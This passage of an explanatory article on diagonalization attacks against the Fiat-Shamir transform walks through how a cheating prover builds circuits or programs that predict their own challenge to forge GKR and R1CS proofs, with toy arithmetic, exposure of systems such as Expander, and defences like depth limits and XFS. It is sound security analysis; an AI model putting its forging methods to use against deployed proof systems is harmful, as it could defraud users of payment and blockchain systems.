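41(1 − X) + 40X = 41 − X.

At the challenge r = 41, this equals 0. The verifier evaluates the extension of the claimed output (0, 0) at the same point and also gets 0. The prover started with a false claim about two outputs and now has to defend a true claim about one number.

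From here on the prover follows the rules. The next step in GKR is to express the value at 41 as a sum over the layer below. Suppose that layer contains 41, 0 and −1, and that the output gates compute 41 + 0 and 41 + (−1). The sum then has two nonzero terms,

(1 − 41) × 41 + 41 × 40 = −1640 + 1640 = 0,

so it really is 0, as the prover needs. Every polynomial that the prover sends in the sumcheck protocol is the correct one. The same is true in all the lower layers, because C* really did perform this computation on the witness 23. At the end, the prover opens the commitment 58, which is an honest commitment to that witness.

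If the verifier repeated all the arithmetic that follows the first challenge, it would find no mistake. In terms of round-by-round soundness, the conversation was doomed when the prover claimed (0, 0), but was no longer doomed after the first challenge.

The attack works for any hash value, not just 41. If the hash had been 12, the true output would have been (12, 11), with the extension 12 − X, and the challenge would also have been 12. The verifier therefore accepts with probability 1, and the prover doesn't have to search for a commitment that works.

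If the prover gives C* the witness 24 instead, this guarantee no longer holds. The circuit then hashes 24 as the digest, while the verifier still hashes 23. Both use the commitment to 24, but their hash inputs differ, so the results will match only by chance.

### The same circuit with a live verifier

C* is harmless in the interactive protocol. It still computes the hash and outputs (41, 40), but the verifier picks r at random after the prover has named the circuit, the claimed output and the commitment. The chance that r is 41 is 1/97. If the verifier picks 10 instead, the true extension equals 31 and the prover has to defend the false value 0. In a field with 2^128 elements, the chance of picking the bad challenge is 1/2^128.

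A cheating prover also has a small chance of escaping in each later round. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, bounds the total probability that a false output claim survives all the layers by

(s_out + Σ (2 · s_i · d_i + 1)) / |F|.

The circuit has 2^(s_out) outputs, the protocol reads 2^(s_i) values at layer i, and d_i is the maximum degree of the polynomials in that layer's sumcheck. C* has two outputs, so s_out is 1 and the first challenge contributes 1/|F| to the bound, the same chance as in the example. For a thousand layers with 2^20 values each, polynomials of degree 4 and a field of 2^128 elements, the bound is about 2^−111.

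Kim checked part of this analysis with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, but all the bounds are for the interactive protocol. Even if the proof of the interactive bound has no errors, an attack can still succeed every time after the Fiat-Shamir transform.

An ordinary cheat who keeps trying new hashes succeeds far less often, because the bad challenge in that case doesn't depend on the hash. C* ensures that whatever challenge the hash produces is the bad one.

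This is also why the security proof in the random oracle model doesn't apply here. If we replace the hash value 41 with 12, as in that proof, the true output changes to (12, 11) and the bad challenge also changes to 12.

### What "for every hash function" means

Theorem 1 shows that for each pair of hash function and commitment scheme that can be computed within the depth limit, there is a circuit that defeats the system. The prover can choose this circuit after learning which pair the system uses. The theorem does not provide one circuit that defeats all hash functions.

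A circuit that contains SHA-256, for example, doesn't work against a verifier that hashes with BLAKE2, because their results would almost never match. But a prover who knows that the verifier uses BLAKE2 can put BLAKE2 in a new circuit. Picking the hash function at random from a large family doesn't help either if the prover sees the choice before settling on a circuit.

Like the attack on the toy protocol, this one reveals no weakness in any particular hash function. The prover only evaluates the function normally, as any honest prover or verifier must be able to do. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) describes the result as applying to any concrete hash function, meaning any that people can run, unlike a random oracle.

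The attack also does not depend on careless hashing. In the system that Khovratovich and colleagues attack, the hash includes the circuit digest, the claimed output and the commitment. Green notes that a separate class of attacks targets systems that leave part of the statement out of the hash, which lets a cheat change that part afterwards.

### A false statement about the prover's own circuit

The attack is the kind of algorithm that adaptive soundness rules out. It produces C*, an empty input, the output (0, 0), and a proof made up of α, the GKR messages and the opening of the commitment. The attacker only has to build the circuit and make one honest proof about it.

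No witness makes C* output (0, 0), so the attack also breaks basic soundness. This is worse than failing to show that the prover knows a witness.

The attack in Theorem 1 requires the prover to choose the circuit. If an auditor has already fixed a circuit that scores a model on a test, the developer can't use Theorem 1 to prove a false score with it. The theorem also leaves open whether the prover could hide the attack inside a useful program. Khovratovich and colleagues describe separate attacks for circuits that compute the right function and for universal circuits, which can run any program given to them as input.

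The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but still "highly contrived", and doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. The circuit C* is contrived, and a false proof that it outputs (0, 0) is useless to a thief on its own. But the attack works on a standard protocol, which the company Polyhedra offers in a system called Expander. In the earlier counterexamples the protocol itself was contrived, and Ran Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way". In the 2025 attack only the circuit is contrived, and a cheating prover has a good reason to write one like it.

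The practical risk depends on who writes the circuit and how carefully others read it. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that real applications are unlikely to choose programs containing the malicious code, because other programs would probably be more efficient. He was more worried in the near term about ordinary bugs in Fiat-Shamir implementations. Canetti considered the attack "probably a pretty serious" one. Programmers often modify code to run on different operating systems, and complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might add the malicious part unnoticed.

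## False proofs about circuits that compute the right function

A verifier who read the circuit from Theorem 1 would have no reason to accept it, since it only hashes its own digest. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, Matthew Green calls a simplified version "silly" but adds that an apparently useless flaw can sometimes lead to a serious attack. Khovratovich and colleagues develop this flaw into two such attacks. The first rewrites a useful circuit so that it computes the same function but lets the prover "prove" any output. The second targets fixed circuits that run whatever program the prover supplies.

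### Rewriting a circuit without changing its function

Quanta Magazine explains the rewriting with a homework example. A student wants to prove that a private set of answers gets a good mark from a grading program. The student replaces the program with another that marks every set of answers exactly as the original does, then uses it to produce a false proof that bad answers got a good mark.

Theorem 2 starts from a useful circuit C of depth d. The prover picks any input x\* and any output y\*, and builds a circuit C\* for which C\*(x, w) = C(x, w) whatever x and w are. The prover can still produce an accepting proof that some witness w gives C\*(x\*, w) = y\*, whether or not that is true. As in the basic attack, the witness only has to be long enough to hold a circuit digest. The proof system must also allow circuits of depth

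d + d_comm + O(d_h · log ℓ),

where ℓ is the number of outputs and d_comm and d_h are again the depths of the commitment and the hash.

C\* ends with a small component that selects one of two values:

S(a, b, c, d) = (a − b)(c − d) + d.

If a is one more than b, the result is c. If a equals b, the result is d.

Suppose that the true mark is 3 and the student wants to prove a mark of 90. C\* computes a number γ, which we can take to be 41, and gives the selector the inputs 41, 40, 3 and 90. The output is

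(41 − 40)(3 − 90) + 90 = 3,

which is the true mark. Any other γ would give the same result, because the first two inputs are always γ and γ − 1. With 0 and 0 in their place, the selector would return

(0 − 0)(3 − 90) + 90 = 90.

C\* never gives the selector these inputs. The prover only pretends that it did.

### Hiding the lie inside the circuit

In the basic attack, the true and claimed outputs had the same extension at the first challenge. That won't work here, because C\* has to output the true mark, and 3 and 90 still differ after the first challenge. The prover instead hides the difference among the inputs to the selector.

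GKR works downwards from the output, so the prover and verifier deal with the selector first. They reduce the claim about its output to a claim about the extension of its list of inputs at a random point r′. During these rounds the prover behaves as if the list were (0, 0, 3, 90). All its messages are correct for that list, because the selector outputs 90 on those inputs.

The real list is (γ, γ − 1, 3, 90), so the prover needs the two lists to have the same extension at r′. Let z₁ and z₂ be the coordinates of a point, and put the four entries at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in that order. The lists differ only in their first two entries, so the real extension minus the fake one is

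γ(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) + (γ − 1)z₁(1 − z₂) = (γ − z₁)(1 − z₂).

This is zero whenever z₁ = γ. Circuits with more outputs have longer lists, which add factors of the form 1 − zᵢ, but the factor γ − z₁ remains. The prover therefore needs a circuit whose γ equals the first coordinate of r′.

For example, let γ be 41 and r′ be (41, 5). The first two entries of the real list contribute

41 × (−40) × (−4) + 40 × 41 × (−4) = 6560 − 6560 = 0,

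the same as the two zeros in the fake list. The entries 3 and 90 are in both lists, and both extensions equal 2 in the field of 97 elements. If the first coordinate of r′ had been 10, the extensions would have differed by 31 × (−4) = −124, which is 70 in this field, and the prover would still have had a false claim to defend.

C\* computes γ with a procedure that acts out the start of its own proof:

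1. Read the witness as a circuit digest and compute the commitment α.
2. Hash the digest, x\*, y\* and α to get the first challenge.
3. Run the GKR rounds for the selector on the list (0, 0, y, y\*), where y is the true output. Compute the prover's messages honestly for that list, and get the verifier's challenges by hashing.
4. Return the first coordinate of the point r′ at which these rounds end.

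This works because the fake list doesn't contain γ. The prover's messages in these rounds depend only on y, y\* and the challenges, so the circuit can compute them all before it has γ. If the prover used the real list, the messages would depend on γ and γ would depend on a hash of the messages, which is circular.

As before, the prover finishes the circuit, computes its digest and uses the digest as the witness. In the homework example, the student hands in a fingerprint of the grading program instead of answers. C\* correctly gives this submission a mark of 3. The verifier, checking a claim of 90, computes the same hashes as the circuit and gets the same r′. The claim about the fake list is then also true of the real one, so the prover can follow the rules for the rest of the proof.

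Some set of answers would presumably earn a 90, so the statement that such a witness exists is true. The forged proof breaks the further guarantee that the student has such a witness. If C can never output y\*, the statement is false, and the verifier still accepts it.

The hashes account for most of the extra depth. Each challenge is a hash of the messages before it, so the circuit must compute the hashes one after another, and the number of rounds grows with log ℓ. Suppose the useful circuit has 1,000 layers and 1,024 outputs, and that the commitment takes 300 layers and each hash 200, as before. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, C\* would need 1,000 + 300 + 10 × 200 = 3,300 layers.

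### Why testing cannot find the flaw

C and C\* give the same output on every input, so testing their outputs can't distinguish them. A formal proof that C\* meets its specification wouldn't help either, because C\* does meet it. Khovratovich and colleagues conclude that any security guarantee for this system must depend on how the circuit is written, not just on the function it computes.

Verification work often checks only that a circuit computes the right function. Kim's machine-checked analysis of GKR concerns a circuit that checks changes to a hash tree. Kim treats the hashes as abstract functions and doesn't verify the circuit's components that compute the hash function Poseidon2. Someone could fill this gap by proving that those components compute Poseidon2 correctly, but Theorem 2 implies that a component can compute the right function and still be part of an attack on a Fiat-Shamir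 proof.

Reading the circuit is more promising than testing it. In the plain form given above, C\* is easy to catch because it subtracts γ − 1 from γ, which always gives 1. A compiler that detected this could replace the selector with y and delete the code that computes γ.

A prover who expected an inspection would disguise that code. Khovratovich and colleagues warn that the attack could be hidden by obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but readers can't tell how it works. An inspector can't reject every circuit that contains a hash function, because recursive proofs and Kim's hash-tree circuit both need one. If a developer keeps its circuit confidential, the verifier can't inspect it at all. Arnon and Yogev's defence doesn't need to recognise a malicious circuit, so it works the same way on an obfuscated one.

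Theorem 2 also weakens two of the reasons for not worrying about the basic attack. One is Justin Thaler's point about efficiency. C\* takes more computation than C, but the extra work depends mainly on the hash, the commitment and the number of outputs, so it could be a small share of the total in a very large program with few outputs.

The other reason was that a thief can't use a false proof about a useless circuit. With Theorem 2, the attacker can choose a circuit that checks payments and falsely prove that a payment was valid. Eylon Yogev told Quanta Magazine, "I believe it could be easily used to actually steal money." But the attacker still has to get someone to accept the rewritten circuit, and nobody would write one like it by accident. To that extent, Bruce Schneier's description of the attacks as contrived still fits.

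### Circuits with one canonical form

Khovratovich and colleagues make an exception for simple circuits that have a single canonical form. Some proof systems use GKR only for one small, fixed task. The expected circuit for that task is well known, so a prover can't pass off a different version as equally valid.

The company Succinct documents a circuit of this kind for its zkVM SP1 Hypercube. It is part of the check on table lookups, and all it does is add up a long list of fractions in pairs. Each layer turns two fractions p₀/q₀ and p₁/q₁ into one, with the numerator

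p₀q₁ + p₁q₀

and the denominator q₀q₁. To add 1/2 and 1/3, for instance, it computes 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6, which gives 5/6. Every layer halves the number of fractions, so a list of about a million needs 20 layers.

The prover influences the fractions but not the circuit that adds them. A verifier can write down the formula for every layer in advance, and no layer can contain a hash function.

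### A fixed circuit that runs the prover's program

Khovratovich and colleagues warn against relying on a rule that accepts only circuits containing neither the hash function nor the commitment scheme, because a circuit that can run any program can run one that computes both.

Their first example uses a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads its program from a tape and carries it out. The circuit takes the starting tape as its witness, runs the machine for up to M steps, and outputs the result, or a special symbol if the program hasn't finished. A slightly modified circuit, T′, reads the result as a number γ and outputs (γ, γ − 1). As in the basic attack, the prover claims the output (0, 0), which no program can produce.

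The prover now chooses only the program, not the circuit. T′ is fixed, so its digest is known in advance and the program can contain it as a constant. But the program is now the witness, and the verifier's challenge is a hash whose input includes the commitment to the witness. To predict the challenge, the program has to compute a commitment to its own code.

Programs that can do this are called quines. An ordinary quine prints its own code, and the trick also works in English:

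> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction. The unquoted half uses the quoted half as data, so the text doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself.

A program that can reconstruct its own code can also compute with it. Khovratovich and colleagues prove that for any computable function f there is a program p that outputs f([p]), where [p] is the code of p. The length of p grows only in proportion to that of f. For the attack, f commits to its input and then hashes the digest of T′, the pair (0, 0) and the commitment together. The prover supplies [p] as the witness, so p outputs the challenge γ. T′ then outputs (γ, γ − 1), and the prover continues as in the basic attack.

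By Theorem 9, this family of circuits works against every polynomial-time hash function and commitment scheme, as long as M is large enough. The attack still works if the designer fixes the circuit before choosing the hash function, because the prover can write the new hash function into the program. It therefore breaks even non-adaptive soundness, which covers only provers who fix the statement before learning the hash function. Fixing the circuit first might stop the attack in Theorem 1, which needs a new circuit for each hash function.

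This attack is far from practical. The circuit has to simulate the machine step by step, which makes it extremely deep, and Khovratovich and colleagues call the construction inefficient. They list the properties the circuit needs but do not fully specify it, and they only sketch the proof. Fenzi has since extended the 2025 attack to other proof systems, in which running a program generates the statement to be proved.

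### A universal circuit and commitments that add up

The second example gives up some generality to regain efficiency. A universal GKR circuit takes a witness in two parts, a description w_C of another circuit and an input w_in, and outputs the result of running that circuit on w_in. It can run any circuit up to a fixed size and depth.

The basic attack doesn't seem to carry over. The inner circuit would have to compute the commitment to the whole witness, which includes its own description. A quine could do this, but many commitment schemes offer a cheaper way because they are additively homomorphic, meaning that the commitment to a sum is the sum of the commitments. For such a scheme,

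comm(w) = comm(w_C) + comm(w_in),

where zeros fill the missing part of the witness in each term on the right. The prover first writes the inner circuit, then commits to its description, and places that commitment in the input. The inner circuit commits to its input, adds the number it was given, and has the commitment to the whole witness.

In a toy scheme, let the commitment to (a, b) be 3a + 7b in the field of 97 elements, and let the number 5 stand for the description of the inner circuit. The commitment to the description alone is 3 × 5 = 15, so the prover uses 15 as the input. The inner circuit computes 7 × 15 = 105 and adds 15 to get 120, or 23 in this field. The commitment to the full witness (5, 15) is 3 × 5 + 7 × 15, which is also 23, so the inner circuit computes this commitment without using the number 5.

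From there the inner circuit computes the challenge γ and outputs (γ, γ − 1), while the prover claims the output is (0, 0). Some other inner circuit does output (0, 0), so it is true that a suitable witness exists. But the claim about the circuit and input that the prover committed to is false, and this is the claim that matters for most uses of a universal circuit.

Theorem 10 covers elliptic-curve commitments, which add up exactly, and lattice-based ones, which add up in a weaker sense. The universal circuit must be deep enough for the inner circuit to compute the commitment and the hash, but the attack doesn't need the enormous depth of the Turing machine version. Khovratovich and colleagues state the theorem informally and only sketch its proof.

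They could not mount the attack directly on commitments that use hash trees together with FRI, a widely used test of whether a table of values comes from a low-degree polynomial. Every value in the table depends on the whole witness, so the top of the tree doesn't split into one part for the circuit and one for the input.

However, many modern FRI-based systems use batching and build a separate tree for each of several polynomials, so the commitment is a collection of tree tops. If the description of the inner circuit has its own tree, the prover can put the top of that tree in the input, and Khovratovich and colleagues say the attack works again.

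They conclude that, for additively homomorphic commitments, a designer would have to make sure that no part of the witness, of any size or in any location, can encode the computation of the commitment and the hash. They think this probably leaves only circuits of limited depth, or circuits that tightly restrict how data can move through them.

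## Which proof systems in use are exposed

Digital signatures, the original use of the Fiat-Shamir transform, are safe from these attacks. A signature proves one fixed kind of statement, that the signer knows a secret key, and a forger can't build a hash function into that statement. Gjøsteen (2025), in *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, writes that the 2025 paper has no bearing on such traditional uses. Modern proof systems are more exposed because their designers want them to prove any computation, including one that runs the system's own hash function.

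The forum post *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* lists two conditions for the 2025 attack besides generality: the prover doesn't have to commit to the intermediate values of the computation, and the witness has room for a commitment or a hash value. The second condition rules out very little, since a hash value is so short. Fewer systems meet the first, and GKR-based systems were the obvious ones to check because they do.

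### Expander and other GKR systems

Khovratovich and colleagues name one deployed system built on the vulnerable argument, Polyhedra's Expander. *Introducing Expander* advertises that the system can prove 4,500 evaluations of Keccak-f per second on a single Apple M3 Max computer. Keccak-f is the core of the hash function that Ethereum uses. A system that proves hash computations must accept circuits deep enough to compute a hash, so Expander's benchmark already went a long way towards meeting the attack's condition on depth. Polyhedra had used Expander in its blockchain product zkBridge and also intended it for zkVMs and machine learning.

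Khovratovich and colleagues told Polyhedra about the attack in late January 2025, while preparing to post their paper. In the paper, they suggest making the hash function deeper or the supported circuits shallower, so that those circuits can't compute the hash. According to Quanta Magazine, Polyhedra quickly released a patch based on the suggestion. The patch blocks the known attack, but Khovratovich and colleagues say it is an open question whether systems with such countermeasures are secure. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes an unrelated coding error in Expander, which Polyhedra fixed in January 2026.

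It is unclear how many other products are in the same position. Khovratovich and colleagues call the argument popular and cite several published variants that seem equally vulnerable. Matthew Green writes in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* that he doesn't know how to evaluate the word "popular", but accepts that newer systems reuse some of the same features.

Remainder is another GKR prover that uses the Fiat-Shamir transform, with Poseidon as its hash function. *Fiat-Shamir*, in Worldcoin's documentation, justifies using the transform by noting that sumcheck and GKR are round-by-round sound, which makes it secure in the random oracle model. This is correct, but the argument system that Khovratovich and colleagues broke was also secure in that model. Remainder's exposure therefore depends on facts that the justification leaves out, such as how deep its circuits can be and whether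 a prover can supply one. If the verifier's side writes every circuit, a dishonest prover cannot use C\*.

Kim is more careful about a different GKR system, citing the 2025 attack as a reason for caution about the Fiat-Shamir step. Kim adds that none of the theorems covers the verifier program people actually run.

### Programs that write their own statements

In August 2026, Fenzi extended the attack to systems in which running a program generates the statement to be proved. Developers usually write a program, and a compiler or similar tool converts it into the statement, such as a list of R1CS equations. Because the list can be very long, a proof system's designers may want to hash only the program and derive the verifier's challenges from that hash.

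Fenzi shows that someone who controls the program's code can then break soundness if the conversion is "expressive enough" and the cheating prover can prepare an accepting transcript before the statement is bound, meaning before the equations themselves are hashed.

A toy version with two equations shows how this can happen. Let e₀ and e₁ be the errors in the two equations, the left side minus the right side when we put in the prover's witness. Both errors should be 0. Instead of checking them separately, the verifier picks a random r and checks that

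e₀(1 − r) + e₁r = 0.

This is the same comparison of lists at a random point, with (0, 0) as one of the lists. Spartan, a proof system for R1CS, starts with this kind of test on a much longer list.

An honest prover has the equations first and the challenge afterwards. A cheat can reverse the order:

1. Commit to a witness consisting only of zeros, and call the commitment α.
2. Write a program P that contains α, works out its own digest, and hashes the two together to get γ.
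3. Have P print the equations 0 × 0 = γ and 0 × 0 = γ − 1.

P can work out its own digest because, like a quine, it can reconstruct its own code. Suppose that γ is 41. The printed equations are then 0 × 0 = 41 and 0 × 0 = 40, which no witness can satisfy. Their errors are −41 and −40. The verifier hashes the digest of P together with α, also gets 41, and computes

−41 × (1 − 41) − 40 × 41 = 1640 − 1640 = 0.

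The verifier accepts two impossible equations because the cheating prover chose them after it had a commitment and knew which challenge would follow. They only had to pass at that challenge.

The trick fails if the challenge is a hash of the printed equations, because P would then have to print a number that depends on the hash of that same number. Fenzi therefore proposes deriving the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program.

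### Why committing to every intermediate value doesn't help

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested that designers could make GKR circuits shallower by committing to some of the intermediate values. Systems for R1CS usually go further, because the prover commits to all the variables in the equations, which include the intermediate values. This seems to protect them from a circuit like C\*, since the attack requires a commitment that does not depend on the hash the circuit computes.

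In the toy attack, however, the equations don't compute a hash. P computed it earlier, while writing them, and only the numbers 41 and 40 remain. So the prover can commit to every value in the proved computation without a circular dependency. The depth of the statement no longer matters either, since checking 0 × 0 = 41 takes almost no depth. An auditor who searched the equations for a hash function wouldn't find one, and would have to read the program that produced them.

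Fenzi shows that variants of two well-known R1CS systems, Spartan and Aurora, belong to the vulnerable class. Spartan, published in 2020, is built on the sumcheck protocol. Aurora was published a year earlier, and Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues describe it in *Aurora* as using lightweight cryptography and plausibly resisting quantum computers. It also has a transparent setup, so nobody has to generate secret parameters that could later be used to cheat. These properties don't prevent the attack, because it doesn't break the underlying cryptography.

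Whether the toy attack works against a product based on Spartan or Aurora depends on what goes into the product's first hash. Two products could use the same version of Spartan, one hashing the equations and the other only the program that generates them, and the attack would work only against the second. A buyer can't tell what is hashed from the name of the proof system and would have to ask.

### What "expressive enough" requires

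The toy attack works only if the conversion to equations lets a program compute the hash and then choose its equations based on the result. A tool that runs arbitrary code while generating equations allows this, but one that accepts only a list of matrix sizes and writes out the standard equations for multiplying those matrices does not.

For the cheat to work, the computation has to happen while the conversion is running. Letting developers enter their own constants isn't enough, because typing 41 into the program would change its digest and therefore the challenge.

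Fenzi describes converting programs into equations as a trend in modern proof systems, and says that the program often comes from an adversary. The usual zkVM workflow is similar. According to *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), the developer writes a program in an everyday language, almost always Rust, and an ordinary compiler translates it into the zkVM's instruction set. The verifier checks the proof against the public inputs, the outputs and an identifier of the compiled program.

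But many zkVMs use the same equations for every program. The prover's program is then part of the data that the equations describe, and it can't print equations of its own, so the toy attack doesn't carry over directly. These zkVMs are closer to the universal circuits that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked. Those attacks concern GKR, however, and don't show that a zkVM built on another protocol is unsound.

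### Attempts to forge proofs through Poseidon

Poseidon, the hash function in the Ethereum Foundation's planned bounty, uses additions and multiplications in a finite field, so it takes little work to compute inside a proof. The same simplicity might make it easier to attack, because attackers can write the whole function as polynomial equations and look for a fast way to solve them.

*Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols* (Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan, 2026) combines the equations for Poseidon with equations for the verifier's checks, so that a solution to the whole system would be a forged proof. Some of its attacks target three-message protocols, and others target low-degree tests similar to FRI.

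Hovhannisyan and colleagues searched for solutions using Gröbner bases, a general method for solving systems of polynomial equations. To make the task easier, they weakened Poseidon, which scrambles its input in repeated rounds, by reducing the number of rounds. Even with heavily reduced parameters, they found no solutions for random instances of these systems. They also tried to bias the challenge by retrying the hash, but none of their attempts produced a meaningful forgery.

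This is limited evidence that Poseidon's simple structure doesn't offer an easy way to forge proofs. The search may have failed only because the method was too slow, and a better algorithm could still find forgeries.

The experiments don't test the diagonalization attack, which only evaluates the hash and never has to solve an equation involving it. The attack also uses a circuit that the prover designed for the purpose, whereas Hovhannisyan and colleagues tried random instances. Even if Poseidon passed every experiment like theirs, the 2025 attack would be unaffected. A hash function that takes less computation inside a circuit also reduces the computation needed for C\*.

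*VRMaaS* (2026) describes a prototype for proofs about a reward model, a model that scores another model's answers during training. The prototype derives its challenges with Poseidon2, Poseidon's successor. Before each challenge, it hashes the full public statement, including a commitment to the model's weights and the identifiers of the request and the configuration. This stops a prover from changing the statement after seeing the challenge. But diagonalization worked against the GKR-based argument, which also hashed its full statement, so this precaution would not stop the attack by itself. It also matters that the provider can't rewrite the computation being proved.

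### The dispute over practical importance

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier argues against a practical threat partly on historical grounds. Researchers have published dozens of papers about failures of the transform since 1986, and Schneier thinks the 2025 result extends them only to "slightly less weird" situations and that reaching natural ones would be a completely different matter. Fenzi's attack has since moved partway toward natural situations. It involves compiling a program into equations, which is entirely natural, but the program is still strange because it hashes its own code to decide which equations to print.

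Gjøsteen suggests that the attack might not break anything in use as long as people choose their circuits independently of the hash function, but isn't sure that this is right. Gjøsteen then asks how anyone would know that the circuits are independent, and answers sarcastically that everyone in the field is an expert and there are no crooks. This is a fair objection to relying on independence, because a verifier who sees only a digest can't tell how the author chose the circuit, and in recursive proofs even honest circuits contain the hash function.

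Eylon Yogev thinks the attack could be used to steal money. Now that researchers have found one flaw in the transform, Yogev expects it to fail soon. Yogev told Quanta Magazine that attackers have "a huge motivation" to break blockchain proofs because so much money depends on them. Ron Rothblum said that blocking the current attack doesn't rule out another one.

Fenzi's paper, nineteen months after the first, supports the prediction that more attacks would follow, but it supports the prediction of theft less strongly. A thief needs a program that contains the attack and a victim who relies on proofs about that program. If a service lets users submit their own programs, the thief can submit this one without anyone's permission. But whoever runs a payment system normally chooses the program that checks its payments, so the thief would have to get them to adopt the malicious version.

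Matthew Green is less certain. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, he calls the attack real but "wildly contrived" and describes three possible outcomes.

In the best case, the danger moves from the proof system to the programs people run on it, which developers already have to check for backdoors. A cryptographic backdoor might be harder to recognise than an ordinary one, but it would affect only the application that contained it.

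In a worse case, someone hides the backdoor so well that no audit can find it. Green is particularly worried about recursive proofs, where the malicious program might be several layers down and the auditor might have only its hash.

In the worst case, one malicious program in a tree of recursive proofs would undermine the proofs about all the other programs, including programs written by careful developers. Green, who compares this to using one bad program to take over a whole computer, doesn't think this worst case could happen but can't rule it out.

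The published attacks already go beyond the best case, because testing can't expose the rewritten circuits of Khovratovich and colleagues. Whether the worse case is real depends on how well an attacker could disguise such a circuit from an expert who knew what to look for, and Khovratovich and colleagues don't demonstrate an obfuscated attack. Nobody has shown how to carry out the worst case, in which the damage spreads to honest programs.

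No known theft has used a diagonalization attack. In a March 2025 talk at the Real World Crypto Symposium, Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues (2025) listed the GKR attack among theoretical attacks with practical implications, along with a flaw that could have let people counterfeit the cryptocurrency Zcash. They listed coding errors in the Fiat-Shamir step separately, as vulnerabilities encountered in practice.

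Events since then fit that division. Justin Thaler had said in 2025 that implementation bugs were the more pressing worry, and by March 2026 OtterSec had reported serious ones in six proof systems. The 2026 exploit of the crypto project FoomCash came from an even simpler mistake: according to Rekt's *Default Settings*, its team skipped one command during setup, which left the verifier broken from the first day.

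## Defences against the attacks

The simplest defence is to ensure that no circuit the system accepts can compute the hash function, so that none can predict the verifier's challenge. Polyhedra's patch for Expander relies on this defence. Researchers have also proposed changing what goes into the hash, adding a puzzle that the circuit can't solve, and using hash functions that have a security proof. A regulator can avoid the transform by sending the challenges live. For the GKR-based argument with a private witness, only the live version has a full security proof, but it loses most of the advantages of a one-message proof.

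### Circuits too weak to compute the hash

The basic attack needs a circuit deep enough to compute a commitment and then hash it. Suppose a system supports circuits of up to 1,000 layers, and the commitment takes 300 layers and the hash 200, as in the earlier examples. The designer could apply the hash function four times in a row. The hash would then take 800 layers and the attack more than 1,100, over the system's limit.

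Khovratovich and colleagues suggest this kind of composition. They also mention limiting the circuit's algebraic degree, which is the highest total power that appears when we write its outputs as polynomials in its inputs. Each layer of multiplications at most doubles the degree, so a circuit with ten such layers has degree at most 1,024.

The designer could instead cut the circuit into shallower pieces, say five pieces of 200 layers, and have the prover commit to the values that pass between them. If a hash computation runs across a boundary, some of its intermediate results are then among the committed values, which creates the circular dependency that C\* has to avoid. The drawback is that the prover must commit to four more sets of values, and avoiding such commitments was the main attraction of GKR.

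Arnon and Yogev consider this approach highly impractical. The verifier also has to compute the hash, so if the hash takes more work than the circuit, the verifier might as well run the circuit. This objection is weaker when only depth is limited, because a hash can be deep but narrow. A verifier can compute 800 layers of hashing quickly, even if each layer of the circuit has a million gates.

Any such limit is harder to reconcile with recursion, because each level would need a hash function that takes more work to compute than the one below. But designers usually want a hash that is easy to compute inside a circuit. The reward-model prototype in *VRMaaS*, for example, achieves this with a version of Poseidon2 that works in the same field as its proofs.

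Arnon and Yogev also doubt that the restriction would guarantee soundness. A function can be hard to compute in general and still have shortcuts on some inputs. The prover influences the hash's inputs by choosing the circuit and the witness, and it could keep trying commitments until it reached an input with a shortcut. To prevent this, the hash function would have to be hard on every distribution of inputs that a prover could produce, which is a much stronger requirement than high depth.

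Assuming that suitably shallow collision-resistant hash functions exist, *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the transform is not safe in general, even when everyone's computations are shallow. The paper considers cheating provers that can run only constant-depth circuits. For every efficient hash function, there is an interactive argument that is sound against all efficient provers, but that even a constant-depth prover can break after the transform. There is also a single argument, sound against constant-depth provers, for which the transform fails with every hash function computable at that depth.

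These arguments are contrived, like those of Goldwasser and Kalai, and the limit applies to the prover rather than to the circuit being proved, so they don't break a patched GKR system. But they do rule out the general theorem. A security proof for depth-limited GKR would therefore have to use the details of that protocol, and nobody has found such a proof.

### Hashing the equations instead of the program

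A depth limit does nothing against Fenzi's attack on generated equations. Fenzi's remedy is to derive the first challenge from the equations themselves.

In the toy version, the equations 0 × 0 = 41 and 0 × 0 = 40 pass only if the challenge is 41. Suppose that hashing the equations gives 12 instead. The verifier then computes

−41 × (1 − 12) − 40 × 12 = 451 − 480 = −29,

which isn't 0, and rejects.

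Fenzi proves that with this change, the system is as sound as the same protocol for equations that don't come from a program. An attack that exploits the conversion step would therefore also have to work without that step.

The drawback is that someone on the verifier's side must run the conversion and hash the whole list of equations, which may be very long. They need to do this only once per program if the verifier keeps the digest. The prover can't supply the digest instead, because the verifier wouldn't know which equations it represented.

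The guarantee also holds only if the transform is safe for the protocol when the equations are fixed. If it isn't, hashing the equations doesn't make it safe. The 2025 attack works on the GKR-based argument even though that argument already hashes a digest of the circuit.

### A puzzle between the commitment and the challenge

Arnon and Yogev's own defence makes the challenge slow to compute but quick to check. They call it XFS, for extended Fiat-Shamir, and define it for protocols with three messages:

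1. The prover computes its first message α as usual.
2. It hashes the circuit digest, x, y and α to get a puzzle z.
3. It finds a solution s to the puzzle.
4. It hashes the same values again together with s, and the result is the challenge ρ.
5. It computes its response to ρ and sends α, s and the response.

The verifier recomputes the puzzle z, checks that s solves it, recomputes ρ and then checks the response. Solving the puzzle takes about ℓ steps, while checking a solution takes far fewer. The designer sets ℓ higher than the size of the circuit C.

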